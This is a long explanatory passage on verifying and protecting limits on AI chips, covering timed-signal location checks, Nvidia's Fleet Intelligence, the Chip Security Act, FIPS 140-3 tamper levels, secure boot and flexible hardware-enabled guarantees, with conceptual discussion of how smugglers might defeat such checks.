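### Inspections, sworn statements and signatures

The simplest check is to send an inspector. If 1 per cent of the chips on a list of 10,000 are missing, an inspector who checks 300 serial numbers at random has about a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip. This proves that the sampled chips were there that day, but someone could move them the next morning. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) therefore combines counting with security cameras. It notes that governments could start such inspections immediately, provided the host country lets the inspectors in.

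A video tour is cheaper than a visit, but IAPS's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that the operator can stage it or use AI to fake the picture. (IAPS is the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group.)

A sworn statement from the operator costs almost nothing and proves only that somebody has accepted liability if the statement is false. That liability is worth something when the signatory is a large company with assets a court can seize, but very little when it is a shell company that will be gone by the time anyone checks.

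In remote attestation, a device produces a signed statement of its identity and the software it is running, which others can check from a distance without relying on the operator's word. The manufacturer puts a private key into each chip and keeps the matching public key. When the chip starts, it computes a short digest of its firmware, which changes if anyone alters the firmware. When a checker sends a random number, the chip uses its private key to sign the number together with the digest. The signature shows which chip answered, the digest shows which firmware it loaded, and the random number shows that the answer is new. In a firmware update, by contrast, the manufacturer signs and the device checks.

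Remote attestation doesn't prove where the chip is. A chip could sign a position from a satellite receiver, but the signature wouldn't rule out spoofing. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* adds that satellite signals often can't get through the walls of a data centre. To establish the location, the checker needs a measurement that the operator doesn't control, such as the time on the checker's own clock.

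### Timing the reply

Delay-based location, also called ping-based location, combines the chip's signature with that clock. It works as follows:

1. A server at a known place, called a landmark, sends the chip a fresh random number and starts timing.
2. The chip signs the number with its private key and sends it back.
3. The landmark stops timing when the reply arrives and checks the signature.
4. It multiplies half the round-trip time by the speed of the signal, which gives the greatest distance the chip can be from the landmark.

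Light in optical fibre travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a signal makes the round trip in 10 milliseconds, it has at most 5 milliseconds each way, so the chip is within 1,000 kilometres. A cautious checker should use 300 kilometres per millisecond, the speed of light in a vacuum, because a smuggler could send the signal by radio, which is faster than fibre.

| Round trip | Greatest distance by fibre | Greatest distance at the speed of light |
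|---|---|---|
| 0.32 ms | 32 km | 48 km |
| 1 ms | 100 km | 150 km |
| 5 ms | 500 km | 750 km |
| 10 ms | 1,000 km | 1,500 km |
| 26 ms | 2,600 km | 3,900 km |

Suppose a licence places a chip in Johor, in southern Malaysia, and the landmark is across the strait in Singapore. A signed reply within 5 milliseconds puts the chip within 750 kilometres, even by the cautious figure. The Chinese island of Hainan is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so the chip can't be there. From Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, the reply would take at least 26 milliseconds by fibre.

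The operator can easily delay the reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away. If an operator in Johor adds 21 milliseconds, the landmark gets a result consistent with Shenzhen, which invites an inspection. To make a chip in Shenzhen appear to be in Johor, its operator would have to remove 21 milliseconds, and the signal would have to travel faster than light does through fibre. Using radio instead could save only about 9 milliseconds.

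This protection works only if the checker treats each delay as setting a maximum distance. Some location systems instead use delays to estimate distances, then calculate the location that fits them best. An operator can shift that calculated location, perhaps into a permitted country, by adding different delays for different landmarks.

Ordinary delays also make the result less precise. Cables rarely run straight, and routers and signing both take time. If a chip needs 4 milliseconds to sign, a chip in the next room appears to be up to 400 kilometres away by the fibre figure. Subtracting those 4 milliseconds is safe only if nobody can make the chip sign faster. Otherwise, a smuggler could cut the signing time to 1 millisecond and make the chip look 300 kilometres nearer than it is.

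### Keeping the key in the chip

Each chip needs its own key. Otherwise, a smuggler could leave one chip in Johor to answer the challenges for a thousand chips moved to China. The smuggler could still leave an ordinary computer in Johor to receive the challenges, but it would lack the keys. It would have to forward each challenge to the chip in Shenzhen and wait for the reply, which adds 26 milliseconds.

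If the smuggler extracts the key, the computer in Johor can sign without the chip. The landmark then receives a valid signature on time, even though the chip is working in Shenzhen. Scher and Thiergart call this the main security problem with this kind of location check, and they expect that chips will need better protection against tampering.

In *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification*, Tee and Happel propose identifying a GPU by a fingerprint of its hardware instead of a stored key, since someone with physical access may be able to extract the key. In small-scale tests, their method re-identified chips with up to 100 per cent accuracy. That is promising, but even at 99.9 per cent accuracy, a check of 100,000 chips would get about 100 wrong. A regulator would therefore need to know the error rate among many thousands of chips of the same model, including after years of heavy use.

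### How many servers, and how accurate

One landmark is enough to rule out a country when the chip is much closer to the landmark than to that country's border, as in Johor. Hanoi is harder because it is less than 150 kilometres from China, so by the cautious figure a landmark there would need to receive a signed reply in under 1 millisecond. In such places, regulators would need landmarks very close to the data centres or would have to use inspections.

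Locating a chip, rather than only ruling places out, takes several landmarks in different directions. If two landmarks are 1,500 kilometres apart and the chip is known to be within 1,000 kilometres of each, it lies where the circles around them overlap, an area 500 kilometres wide and about 1,300 long. A third landmark off to one side can shorten that area considerably.

According to Transformer, IAPS estimated that a worldwide system would need 100 to 500 new servers near major data centres, at about $25,000 each per year. That comes to $2.5 million to $12.5 million a year. However, IAPS's *Location Verification for AI Chips* says that a software-only system would probably cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years. The two estimates are hard to reconcile unless the cheaper system relies mainly on existing servers. This seems possible, since a demonstration with Nvidia's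 H100 chips used servers from Google's cloud service.

Nvidia, the American company that designs most of these chips, has also demonstrated the method privately. Its software used the delay in communicating with Nvidia's servers to approximate a chip's location, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. Google already tracks the AI chips in its own data centres, according to two sources cited in Reuters' *US lawmaker targets Nvidia chip smuggling*. Google's example shows that tracking works on a large scale when the owner wants it to, but it is much weaker evidence that tracking would work against an operator trying to hide the chips.

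The best available estimate, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), is that location checks are accurate to about 20 miles (32 kilometres) at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds; Tool Covers 100K GPUs* (2026). A signal travels that distance and back through fibre in a third of a millisecond. This accuracy is more than enough to tell Malaysia from China, but not to reliably tell central Singapore from the city of Johor Bahru, which are less than 20 miles apart. If a licence names a particular building, some other check is needed to confirm that the chip is there.

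Infobae, relaying MIT Technology Review, reports that CSET also compared costs and in September 2026 found timed signals cheaper than inspections or sworn statements. They are cheaper than inspections because an inspector has to travel to every site, while one landmark can check thousands of chips a day. Why they are cheaper than sworn statements is less clear, although a company that signs one honestly has to count its chips first. If the system covers 100,000 chips, even the high estimate of $12.5 million a year is only $125 a year per chip, and each chip sells for tens of thousands of dollars.

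IAPS suggests combining the methods by timing chips routinely and sending an inspector, or asking for a video tour, when a result looks wrong. Timing can't find a chip in a crate or a warehouse, because the chip has to be running and connected to respond. A chip that never responds may be in China, but it may also be broken, unsold or in a data centre that its owner deliberately keeps offline. CAIS Action Fund's *The Chip Security Act*, which argues for mandatory location checks, recommends on-site audits for offline data centres.

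### Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence

Nvidia introduced its location software, Fleet Intelligence, in December 2025 and made it generally available in May 2026. Customers install an open-source program on their servers, and it sends readings such as temperature, power use and network delay to Nvidia's cloud service. CafeF's *Không gắn thiết bị GPS như AirTag* (2026), citing The Register, says that each data-centre GPU signs these readings with a certificate built in at the factory.

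The signed check, or attestation, doesn't cover every chip that the software can monitor. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) lists three compatible generations, Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but lists attestation only for the last two. The H100, which Transformer says vendors have sold openly at a market in Shenzhen, is a Hopper chip. Without attestation, anyone checking an H100's location has to rely on readings from a server that the operator controls.

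The software was voluntary at first, and Jacobs pointed out in *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide* that smugglers could decline to install it. Nvidia has since begun to require it. By early November 2026, cloud companies in Southeast Asia reportedly had to adopt the software for official partner status, which brings preferred access to chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. On 30 November, Nvidia announced that it would require the software of "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI computing power) outside the United States. CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* adds that Nvidia will check customers' sites after delivery.

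Nvidia says Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. Voltgrid News notes that nobody outside Nvidia has checked the figure, and that Nvidia hasn't said when neoclouds must comply, which chips the requirement covers or what happens to those that refuse. Nvidia also hasn't explained exactly how it will verify location during government audits, so outsiders can't tell whether it uses delays to set a maximum distance or to estimate the actual one.

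The requirement to use the software should work best on companies that want to keep buying from Nvidia. The software is free (Martin, 2026, *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*), so they have little reason to give up future chips by refusing it. A shell company that plans to make one large purchase and then disappear doesn't have this incentive. To guard against this, Nvidia would have to withhold the first delivery until the buyer had a working data centre to connect, or check the buyer in some other way.

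### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would make location checks, now one manufacturer's policy, a condition of export. Members of both parties introduced it in May 2025, and the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026 with "overwhelming support", according to Mondaq's *Navigating GPU Export Controls And AI Use Restrictions In Data Center Operations* (2026). Senators then added a companion version to the annual defence bill. In November the Trump administration was discussing the measure with lawmakers but had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

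Bloomberg's Maggie Eastland reported on 4 December 2026 that the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, the last lawmaker whose consent the sponsors needed, had agreed to include the Act in the final defence bill. Her sources said the text had changed very little. The Act was not yet law, because Congress had not released or passed the final bill. Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

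Eastland describes the Act as directing the Commerce Department to require a location-tracking or inventory-monitoring mechanism for advanced AI chips sent abroad. This leaves the department a wide choice. The House Rules Committee's *Draft ANS for Chip Security Act* (2025), a version from July 2025, would accept any of the following:

- regular on-site audits or inventories at the approved destination
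- regular certifications by a company with its headquarters in the United States, or by its subsidiaries, if it keeps continuous and secure control of the chips
- timed signals from a trusted landmark server
- other methods that can establish location with "significant confidence"

An exporter could therefore comply without timing any replies. The second option is stricter than an ordinary sworn statement, because it excludes foreign shell companies and relies on a signatory within reach of American courts. The draft would also require licence holders to report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had gone to the wrong user or had been the target of tampering.

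The sponsors have changed how much Congress would decide in advance. The 2025 draft gave the Commerce Department a year to impose the first requirements, up from 180 days in the original bill. A later amendment, which the House Rules Committee (2026) published in June, started instead with an assessment of the possible mechanisms and their costs. If the final text follows the amendment, that assessment will come before any requirement.

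Before the Act, the Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department's export-control office, had already required applicants for one type of export authorisation to be able to show that chips hadn't left the destination country. *Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* says the bureau named delay-based location as a possible way to show this.

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO, 2026) expects the Act to create work for 10 full-time employees at the bureau, at a total cost of $12 million from 2026 to 2031. They would write the rules, process licences, find unlicensed exporters and report to Congress. Ten people can't inspect the world's data centres, so the bureau would depend on automatic checks and companies' own reports.

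### Objections from industry and security specialists

Chip companies first argued that the technology wasn't ready. In July 2025 the Semiconductor Industry Association and other trade bodies called the tracking requirements "burdensome" and asked for a review of their technical feasibility before Congress legislated. In March 2026 the association, whose members include Nvidia, called them new, untested and potentially infeasible. Bill Foster, a Democratic congressman and co-sponsor of the Act, told MIT Technology Review that Nvidia's representatives had assured him privately, but never in writing, that the company could do it. Nvidia did not confirm this.

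Nvidia's announcement of 30 November has weakened this objection more than Foster's account could, because a company that requires location software from its own customers can hardly claim that checking location is infeasible. It can still argue that a legal requirement might demand more than its software can do, for instance on Hopper chips. Transformer reports a related argument that major changes to a chip's design usually take two to three years. James Petrie of the Future of Life Institute replies that the necessary key is already inside Nvidia's processors, and one IAPS estimate was that the system could be introduced in as little as six months.

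Another objection concerns security. Nvidia has said it wants "No backdoors. No kill switches. No spyware." in its chips. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law's *Congress' Proposed Chip Security Act Threatens to Create New Cyber Vulnerabilities* compares the Act to the Clipper chip, a 1990s US government project to build a way around encryption into communications equipment. Only one commercial phone ever included the chip, and political support collapsed over the dangers of deliberately weakening security.

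The comparison to the Clipper chip is weak for delay-based location. Clipper would have given the government a way to read private messages, while a landmark needs only a signature and a time, neither of which reveals what the AI chip is computing. The objection is stronger for the software around the check, since any program that runs on thousands of servers and sends data to an outside company can have flaws attackers could use. Publishing the source code, as Nvidia has done, lets customers look for such flaws but doesn't guarantee they will find them.

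The 2025 draft of the Act doesn't require kill switches or prohibit manufacturers from adding them, although CAIS Action Fund says that the Act "explicitly forbids" them. The draft says that nothing in it directs the Commerce Department to require mechanisms that could hinder a chip's functions, such as a kill switch or geofencing. It also says that the Act should not be read as requiring hardware-based location checks.

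The Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law also argues that location methods can be brittle, that nobody has tested them at scale, and that operators can easily fake the ones that rely on a device reporting its own position. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* concedes that checks in software or firmware are easier to fake than tamper-proof hardware, but argues that a large data centre would have to fake the location of many thousands of chips. That argument is strong if each key takes hours of laboratory work to extract, but weak if somebody finds a software flaw that reveals keys, because they could then use the same program on every chip.

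Nvidia worries that foreign customers will distrust chips that report their location. China's cybersecurity regulator has questioned the company about possible backdoors, which Nvidia denies having. Transformer reports a fear that customers might switch to Chinese suppliers such as Huawei, but describes Huawei as far behind in quality and scale. Customers who need the most powerful chips have few alternatives for now, so the effect on sales is probably small, but it could grow as Chinese chips improve.

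### Locating a chip does not disable it

Like Remote ID, a location check only provides information. Fleet Intelligence can report that a GPU is running in a forbidden country, but Jacobs notes that it cannot switch the GPU off or change its behavior. Infobae says the same of the Chip Security Act. IAPS treats remotely locking or slowing a chip as a separate mechanism that manufacturers would have to add.

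After a bad result, the bureau can still open an investigation, prosecutors can charge the exporter, and Nvidia can refuse to sell the customer any more chips. Those steps may prevent the next shipment, but the chips already in Shenzhen will keep working and are probably beyond the reach of any American court.

Location checks also can't show who is using a chip. A Chinese company can rent computing power from a data centre in Johor, and the chips there will still pass every check. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that such remote access provides about a fifth of China's AI computing power. A separate rule, which the bureau issued on 16 November 2026, requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives Chinese companies access to more than the equivalent of about 760 H100s. Enforcing it depends on data centres knowing who their customers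 are and answering questions about them.

Foster plans to go further in 2027 with a bill that would require a licence to operate an advanced processor. Each chip would have to verify its licence before going online. This requirement would be a full operating limit, and it would give smugglers a much stronger reason to tamper with the chip.

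## Protecting a limit against tampering

If an AI chip needed a valid licence to run, as Foster proposes, disabling the licence check could be worth as much to a smuggler as the chip itself. Anyone who limits a device that other people hold has to decide what protecting the limit should achieve and how strong the protection should be.

Tamper resistance makes an unauthorised change difficult, as a locked steel box does. Tamper evidence makes the change leave a trace, such as a broken numbered seal across the lid. Tamper response makes the device react, for example by erasing keys it needs to work when a switch under the lid is triggered. The seal only helps if someone inspects it, and the switch won't detect an attacker who gets in through the side of the box.

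### The four levels of FIPS 140-3

Part 89 requires drone makers to protect Remote ID against tampering but doesn't specify how strong the protection must be. FIPS 140-3, a US government standard published by NIST, sets out four increasing, qualitative levels of protection for cryptographic modules, which are devices or programs that store keys and use them to encrypt or sign data. Many operating limits depend on such keys, so the levels are useful even for products outside the standard. The table gives the main physical requirements, drawn from the chipmaker AMD's guide *Physical Security* (2024) and an overview by the testing firm atsec (2019).

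| Level | What the module needs | What happens if somebody opens it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Production-grade components with a standard protective coating | Possibly nothing |
| 2 | Tamper evidence and an opaque covering | The opening leaves a visible trace |
| 3 | A strong enclosure or coating, protection against probing through openings, and sensors on covers and doors | Opening a cover erases the unprotected keys |
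| 4 | Sensors around the whole enclosure and protection against deliberately caused faults | Breaking in at any point erases the unprotected keys |

Tamper-evident seals must carry unique numbers from level 3 upwards. Otherwise, an attacker could break a seal and replace it with an identical one. Levels 3 and 4 also cover attempts to weaken a module by forcing it outside its normal operating conditions, such as its temperature range. At level 3, the manufacturer can either build in protection or have the module tested under such conditions, but level 4 requires built-in protection.

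FIPS validation involves outside scrutiny, which Part 89's declarations lack. Laboratories test each module and submit their results to a joint US and Canadian programme, which, as NIST explains, reviews them before validating the module. But a FIPS level doesn't correspond to a probability, as Performance Level d does, or to the number of hours or dollars an attack would take.

Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, counted only four devices at the top level, level 4, all sold by IBM or Private Machines. They knew of no public break of these devices, although somebody had broken an older IBM model.

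A buyer should check what the certificate covers. AMD notes that a chip can supply many of the required functions, but the equipment maker must supply the coatings and enclosure. A certificate also doesn't show whether the limit is set correctly.

### Checking software each time the device starts

A signed update keeps a doctored file out of a device only if the file goes through the normal update process. Somebody with physical access may aim to change the stored firmware directly. Secure boot guards against this by checking the firmware every time the device starts:

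1. The processor runs a small program that the factory fixed permanently in the chip.
2. This program checks the manufacturer's signature on the next program, the loader, and runs it only if the signature is valid.
3. The loader checks the main firmware in the same way before running it.
4. If a check fails, the device stops or starts a signed recovery copy.

Each stage verifies the next, so the whole chain depends on the permanent program. Because nobody can alter that program, the manufacturer can't correct a mistake in it with an update. Secure boot also protects only what the signatures cover, so it doesn't detect a change to an unsigned settings file.

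Old firmware still has a valid signature, so a drone that checks only signatures will accept it. An owner who kept DJI's September 2023 update, which lifted the Mini 4 Pro's height limit for a month, could reinstall it on such a drone. Rollback protection prevents this by storing the lowest acceptable version number in protected memory and raising it after an update. If the minimum is version 8, the drone rejects version 7 even though its signature is valid.

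Preventing drones from returning to older software leaves honest operators stuck with a new version even if it makes the camera fail. It also has no effect on a drone whose owner never installs the new version. The manufacturer needs some way to make the update compulsory for that owner, such as a licence that expires.

Keys need separate protection because the main processor runs a lot of software, and a flaw in any of it might expose whatever is in memory. Many devices therefore keep their private keys in a small security chip. The main processor sends the chip data to sign and gets back a signature, but the key never leaves the chip, which is a property remote attestation depends on. An attacker who takes over the main processor can still request signatures while in control, but can't copy the key and use it elsewhere.

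Secure boot is weaker against someone with physical access to the device. Petrie and Aarne describe physical attacks that aim to make the processor accept a signature it should reject. A common defence is to repeat the check and compare the results, so that a single induced error isn't enough. Firmware protection therefore usually needs some physical protection as well.

### Seals, sensors and erased keys

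The cheapest physical protection is a seal that nobody can remove without damaging it, so that a broken seal is evidence of tampering. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting methods from nuclear monitoring, which combines seals with round-the-clock cameras. They note that some Cold War seals could apparently be defeated, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of the chips in a data centre without anyone noticing.

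Tampering usually becomes harder to hide as the number of opened devices grows. Suppose an inspector has only a 1 per cent chance of spotting each false seal. If a forger has opened 10 devices and the inspector examines them all, the chance of finding at least one false seal is about 10 per cent. With 1,000 devices, it is above 99.9 per cent. This assumes that the forger's mistakes are independent. A method that leaves no trace would work equally well on 10 devices or 1,000.

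An enclosure with sensors can respond to tampering before an inspector finds it. A fine mesh of wire in its walls carries a small current, and a circuit measures the mesh's electrical properties. Cutting or drilling through the wall changes the measurement, and the circuit erases the keys. Other sensors can watch for unusual temperatures, voltages, light or radiation. The circuit needs a battery, because otherwise an attacker could disable it by unplugging the device before cutting into it.

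Some designs do without the battery by deriving the key from the enclosure. Tiny differences between meshes give each device a different key, and damaging the mesh destroys the key. However, Petrie and Aarne estimate that generating the key could take seconds, while active sensors can respond within milliseconds. An enclosure may therefore need active sensors as well.

Erasing keys protects secrets but doesn't necessarily stop the device. If the keys only sign reports, a chip without them can keep computing but can't prove anything about itself. To enforce a limit, the response to tampering must remove something the device can't run without or permanently damage the circuits. Petrie and Aarne list options such as a voltage surge from charged capacitors, or thousands of tiny one-way switches that the chip's designers would have to build in.

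If a tamper response permanently damages the device, false alarms are expensive, and on a moving machine they can be dangerous. A drone that disables itself in flight because a hard gust has cracked its case may fall on someone. The drone should instead record the alarm, land and then stay grounded. The sensor circuit also needs to be separate from anything that accepts remote commands, or an attacker could use the tamper response to destroy every device at once.

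### A company driver and a forgotten key

Two well-known limits failed without anyone having to defeat their main protection. In 2021 Nvidia tried to make its GeForce RTX 3060 graphics card less attractive to people who mined the cryptocurrency Ethereum, because their purchases were worsening a shortage of such cards. HotHardware's *NVIDIA Confirms GeForce RTX 3060 ETH Mining Limiter Was Accidentally Deactivated* describes how Nvidia halved the card's mining speed by combining changes to its hardware, its firmware and its driver, the program through which a computer controls the card.

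According to TechSpot's *Nvidia removes driver that bypassed the RTX 3060's Ethereum mining limiter*, Nvidia had called the limiter "unhackable", but then released a test driver for developers that restored full mining speed for owners who installed it. Nvidia said the driver had "inadvertently included code used for internal development", which lifted the limit in some configurations. It withdrew the driver, but copies were already widely available online.

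AnandTech's *NVIDIA Fumbles, Releases GeForce RTX 3060 Driver Without Anti-Mining Throttle* treats the release as a case of a system failing at its weakest link. That link was Nvidia's control over its own releases. Signature checks couldn't have stopped the driver, because it came from Nvidia. A manufacturer whose engineers need versions without the limit should sign them with a separate key that only the engineers' devices accept. Rollback protection would block the driver only on cards that had already recorded a newer version as their minimum.

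In 2017 attackers got into the network of a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia and reached its
Triconex safety controllers, made by Schneider Electric. A safety controller is separate from the computers that run the plant, and shuts equipment down when conditions such as pressure become dangerous. The Triconex has a physical key switch meant to block changes to its program during normal running. Somebody had left the switch in the programming position, so the attackers could load their own code over the network. The attack was discovered because the controllers detected a fault and shut the plant down.

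A key switch is a good defence against a remote attacker, who can't turn it, but it only works in the right position. Engineers who change the program often and have a long walk to the cabinet have a strong incentive to leave the switch in the programming position. For far less than the cost of a better enclosure, the plant can sound an alarm whenever the switch has been in that position for more than an hour, and have somebody outside the engineering team check it on each shift.

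### Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG, is the most ambitious design for protecting limits on AI chips. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) describe it in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, a report for the British research agency ARIA. The design is based on an idea by their co-author David Dalrymple, and is meant to let rival states prove to each other how they use their chips, and bind themselves to rules if they choose, without revealing their AI models.

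One design puts the AI chip, its memory and a second, much smaller computer called the guarantee processor in a secure enclosure. In the strongest version, all data and instructions going to the chip pass through the guarantee processor, which can inspect or block them and encrypt whatever leaves the enclosure. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links to other chips would take about 3 per cent of the H100's computing power, and that encrypting all the traffic to its memory would take about 11 per cent.

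Outsiders can check a small, separate guarantee processor more thoroughly than a large device, an advantage it shares with NASA's Safeguard unit for drones. The processor's design would be open source, so that Chinese and American engineers could each check it for the other country's backdoors. Inspectors could also take finished processors apart and compare them with the published design. For extra assurance, an enclosure could hold three processors from different manufacturers that vote on each decision.

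The type of enclosure needed depends on what the parties want. If they only want truthful reports about past use, tamper evidence may be enough, because a state that wants to appear compliant has to avoid leaving traces. If they want a rule to hold in future, the enclosure must be able to disable the chip, because a state that has openly abandoned an agreement doesn't care about a broken seal.

### Rules a guarantee processor could enforce

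Petrie and colleagues list many possible rules. A chip could be set to run only in an approved region or only with a current licence. It could connect to only a fixed number of other chips, which would limit cluster size. It could require safety tests during training, or release a finished model only in encrypted form, so only approved chips could run it.

The most fully developed example is a cap on the number of calculations used to train a model, a rough measure of how capable the model may be. Counting calculations on one chip is fairly simple, but a large training run uses thousands of chips that keep exchanging results, and adding up their totals at each exchange would count the same work repeatedly. Suppose chip A does 2,000 calculations and sends the result to chip B, which does 1,000 more and sends its result back with a total of 3,000. If chip A adds this to its own 2,000, it gets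 5,000 instead of the correct 3,000.

Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having each guarantee processor keep a list with an entry for each chip whose work could have influenced its data. The processor sends the list with the data. The receiver adds any new chips to its own list and, for chips already there, keeps the higher figure. In the example, both lists end up with 2,000 for A and 1,000 for B. A list of a million chips would take up roughly 30 megabytes, which is small compared with the data such chips normally exchange.

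A developer could still try to save a half-trained model, reload it as supposedly new data and restart the count from zero. The design would therefore delay large amounts of unexplained data, perhaps for three months. If the cap were 10^26 calculations, reaching 10^27 would take ten runs with nine waits between them, or at least 27 months. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.) The developer could still train the larger model, but it would take considerably longer.

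A guarantee processor cannot enforce some rules, however secure it is. A program that searches for security flaws does much the same calculations whether its user means to repair the flaws or exploit them. Petrie and colleagues acknowledge that the hardware can enforce only distinctions that show up in the computation.

### Who could change the rules

The rules have to be changeable because AI methods change and software has mistakes. Petrie and colleagues leave open who could change them, with options ranging from the chip's owner to a group of states. The guarantee processor would hold a list of public keys and accept an update only if it had valid signatures from enough different parties on the list.

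The number of signatures required for an update determines both who can change a rule and who can block a change. If an update needs three signatures out of five, any three parties can impose a new rule or block one. Requiring four protects a minority better, since two parties can then block an unwelcome rule, but they can also block an urgent security repair. Petrie and Aarne suggest different thresholds for different changes, such as a simple majority for adjusting a number within a set range and a larger one for replacing the whole system. Because an update could also change the list of signatories, that kind of change needs the highest threshold.

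Owners might refuse to install a stricter rule. To prevent this, each chip would need a fresh licence from time to time, and the licence would state the lowest software version allowed to run. With three-month licences, an owner could put off a new rule for up to three months. Somebody could deliver the licence on a memory stick, so the chip wouldn't need an internet connection.

States might not buy chips that a foreign majority could switch off. Petrie and Aarne therefore consider a permanent minimum, under which a chip could always run at reduced speed whatever the signatories decided. But nobody could repair a security flaw in that permanent part without the owner's cooperation.

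### What nobody has built

Much of this has not been built. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that measures a chip's power use, but that is far from a sealed system that controls what the chip does. Their plan divides the remaining work into four projects: a tamper-evident enclosure, a trustworthy guarantee processor, a reliable record of what the chips compute, and programs that check the record against the rules. Their estimates for these projects total roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not including the work of combining the parts. They estimate the whole effort would cost $10 million to $100 million.

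Heat makes the enclosure hard to secure. The security modules that reach FIPS level 4 are much smaller systems, while a single Nvidia B200 chip gives off up to 1,200 watts. Air or liquid has to carry that heat out through openings in the walls, and an attacker could get in through any of them.

Repairs are also a problem, because an enclosure's sensors cannot distinguish opening it to fix a chip from an attack. If each chip has a 5 per cent chance of failing in a year, an enclosure with 8 chips has about a one-in-three chance of at least one failure that year, and a rack of 72 has a 97 per cent chance. Designers could include spare chips or use smaller enclosures, but both cost money.

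Petrie and Aarne wanted the system ready for large-scale use by 2027. They thought a version added to existing equipment could take two to four years from April 2025, or until 2027 to 2029, if it proved straightforward to fit. Chips with a built-in version would take roughly four to eight years to replace older chips in advanced AI development. As of 2026, the 2027 target looks unrealistic for anything beyond trials.

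Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), researchers at RAND and elsewhere, expect technical checks in and around AI chips to remain possible to circumvent until research makes substantial progress. Their working paper, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, has not been formally peer reviewed. It lists tamper-proof server enclosures among the technologies that still need to be designed. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews could start much sooner, though it is unclear how well they would work against a determined state.

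### How ready are the other chip mechanisms?

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates the readiness of 20 mechanisms, including FlexHEG. Seven monitor how people use AI chips, six verify claims about that use, and seven enforce rules. The four grades run from "currently deployable" to "speculative", and several mechanisms get different grades for different versions.

| | At least one version ready now | All versions need research or are speculative |
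|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | Cloud companies' records, recognising AI training from its computing pattern, power measurements, analysis of trade data | Counting calculations on the chip |
| Enforcement | Refusing cloud customers, export controls, licences based on reporting, controls on chipmaking equipment | Off-switches in the chip, remote disabling |

Ansari concludes that the mechanisms most needed to verify an international treaty are also the least mature. Four of the seven monitoring mechanisms and four of the seven enforcement mechanisms have a version that works now. Readiness differs mainly between mechanisms built into the chip and those that rely on companies, officials and paperwork. Every enforcement mechanism that is ready now is of the second kind. The versions in which the chip itself would block prohibited use, including hardware-enforced licences and built-in limits on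 its connections, all need research or are speculative.

The method supports a rough sorting but not fine distinctions. One author assigned all the grades from published literature, without a panel of experts, as the paper acknowledges. The paper describes its review as systematic but gives no search terms or rules for including sources, so another researcher couldn't repeat it. Its text also describes controls on chipmaking equipment as partly deployable now, while the paper's summary table lists them only as near-term. The table above follows the text.

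Some of the grades are already out of date. In April 2026 Ansari rated software that locates chips by timing signals as near-term, and Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available the following month. Governments or chipmakers could have secretly developed other mechanisms further than the literature shows. But the low grades for built-in enforcement agree with what Petrie, Aarne and Baker's group say about their own proposals, even though Petrie and Aarne have every reason to be optimistic about theirs.

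### Does the owner always win?

Security engineers often argue, with good reason, that an owner with physical possession and enough time will defeat any protection. The owner can work unobserved, buy several copies and ruin some while learning. The designer has to commit to a defence years in advance, so the owner can use tools invented later. Petrie and Aarne accept that hardware security favours the attacker more than cryptography does, and that states can probably break the best enclosures now on sale.

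A limit on an AI chip doesn't need to hold for ever, because chips lose their value. Petrie and Aarne cite figures from the research institute Epoch AI suggesting that an old generation of chips drops out of the most advanced AI work about three to four years after a new one appears. Suppose an attacker has 10,000 chips, and a specialist laboratory needs two days to open each one without triggering its defences. In four years, one laboratory would unlock only about 730 of them, but ten would unlock about 7,300. The delay therefore protects most of the chips only if the attacker has few such laboratories.

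Tamper response also raises the average cost of a successful attack. An attempt to unlock a chip might cost $5,000 in labour, which is the full cost per unlocked chip if every attempt works. If one attempt in five destroys a $30,000 chip, five attempts cost $25,000 in labour and $30,000 in hardware, and yield four unlocked chips at $13,750 each. A smuggler whose customers will pay an extra $20,000 per chip still makes a profit, so this defence would reduce the trade without ending it. The designer has to compare the cost of an attack with the attacker's likely gain, which may be only a better view for an ordinary drone owner.

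Tamper detection deters an owner who has something to lose by being caught. A cloud company that wants to keep buying from Nvidia can't risk a broken seal, even if it could easily open the box. Ansari argues for applying the same standard to states, so that tampering leaves evidence inspectors can find later, as in nuclear inspections. Detection doesn't deter a buyer who plans to disappear or a government that no longer cares about being caught, so only tamper resistance and response are useful against them.

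These calculations assume that the attacker has to start again with each device. That assumption fails if the devices share a key, or if breaking the first one reveals a software flaw that works on all of them. An owner who spends six months on one drone can then publish the key or the flaw, and thousands of others can remove the limit in an afternoon. Keys derived from an enclosure have the same weakness if they protect only firmware common to every chip, because a single dishonest employee could leak that firmware. Buyers of protected devices should therefore ask how much breaking one device would help an attacker break the others.

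## Deciding who may lift a limit

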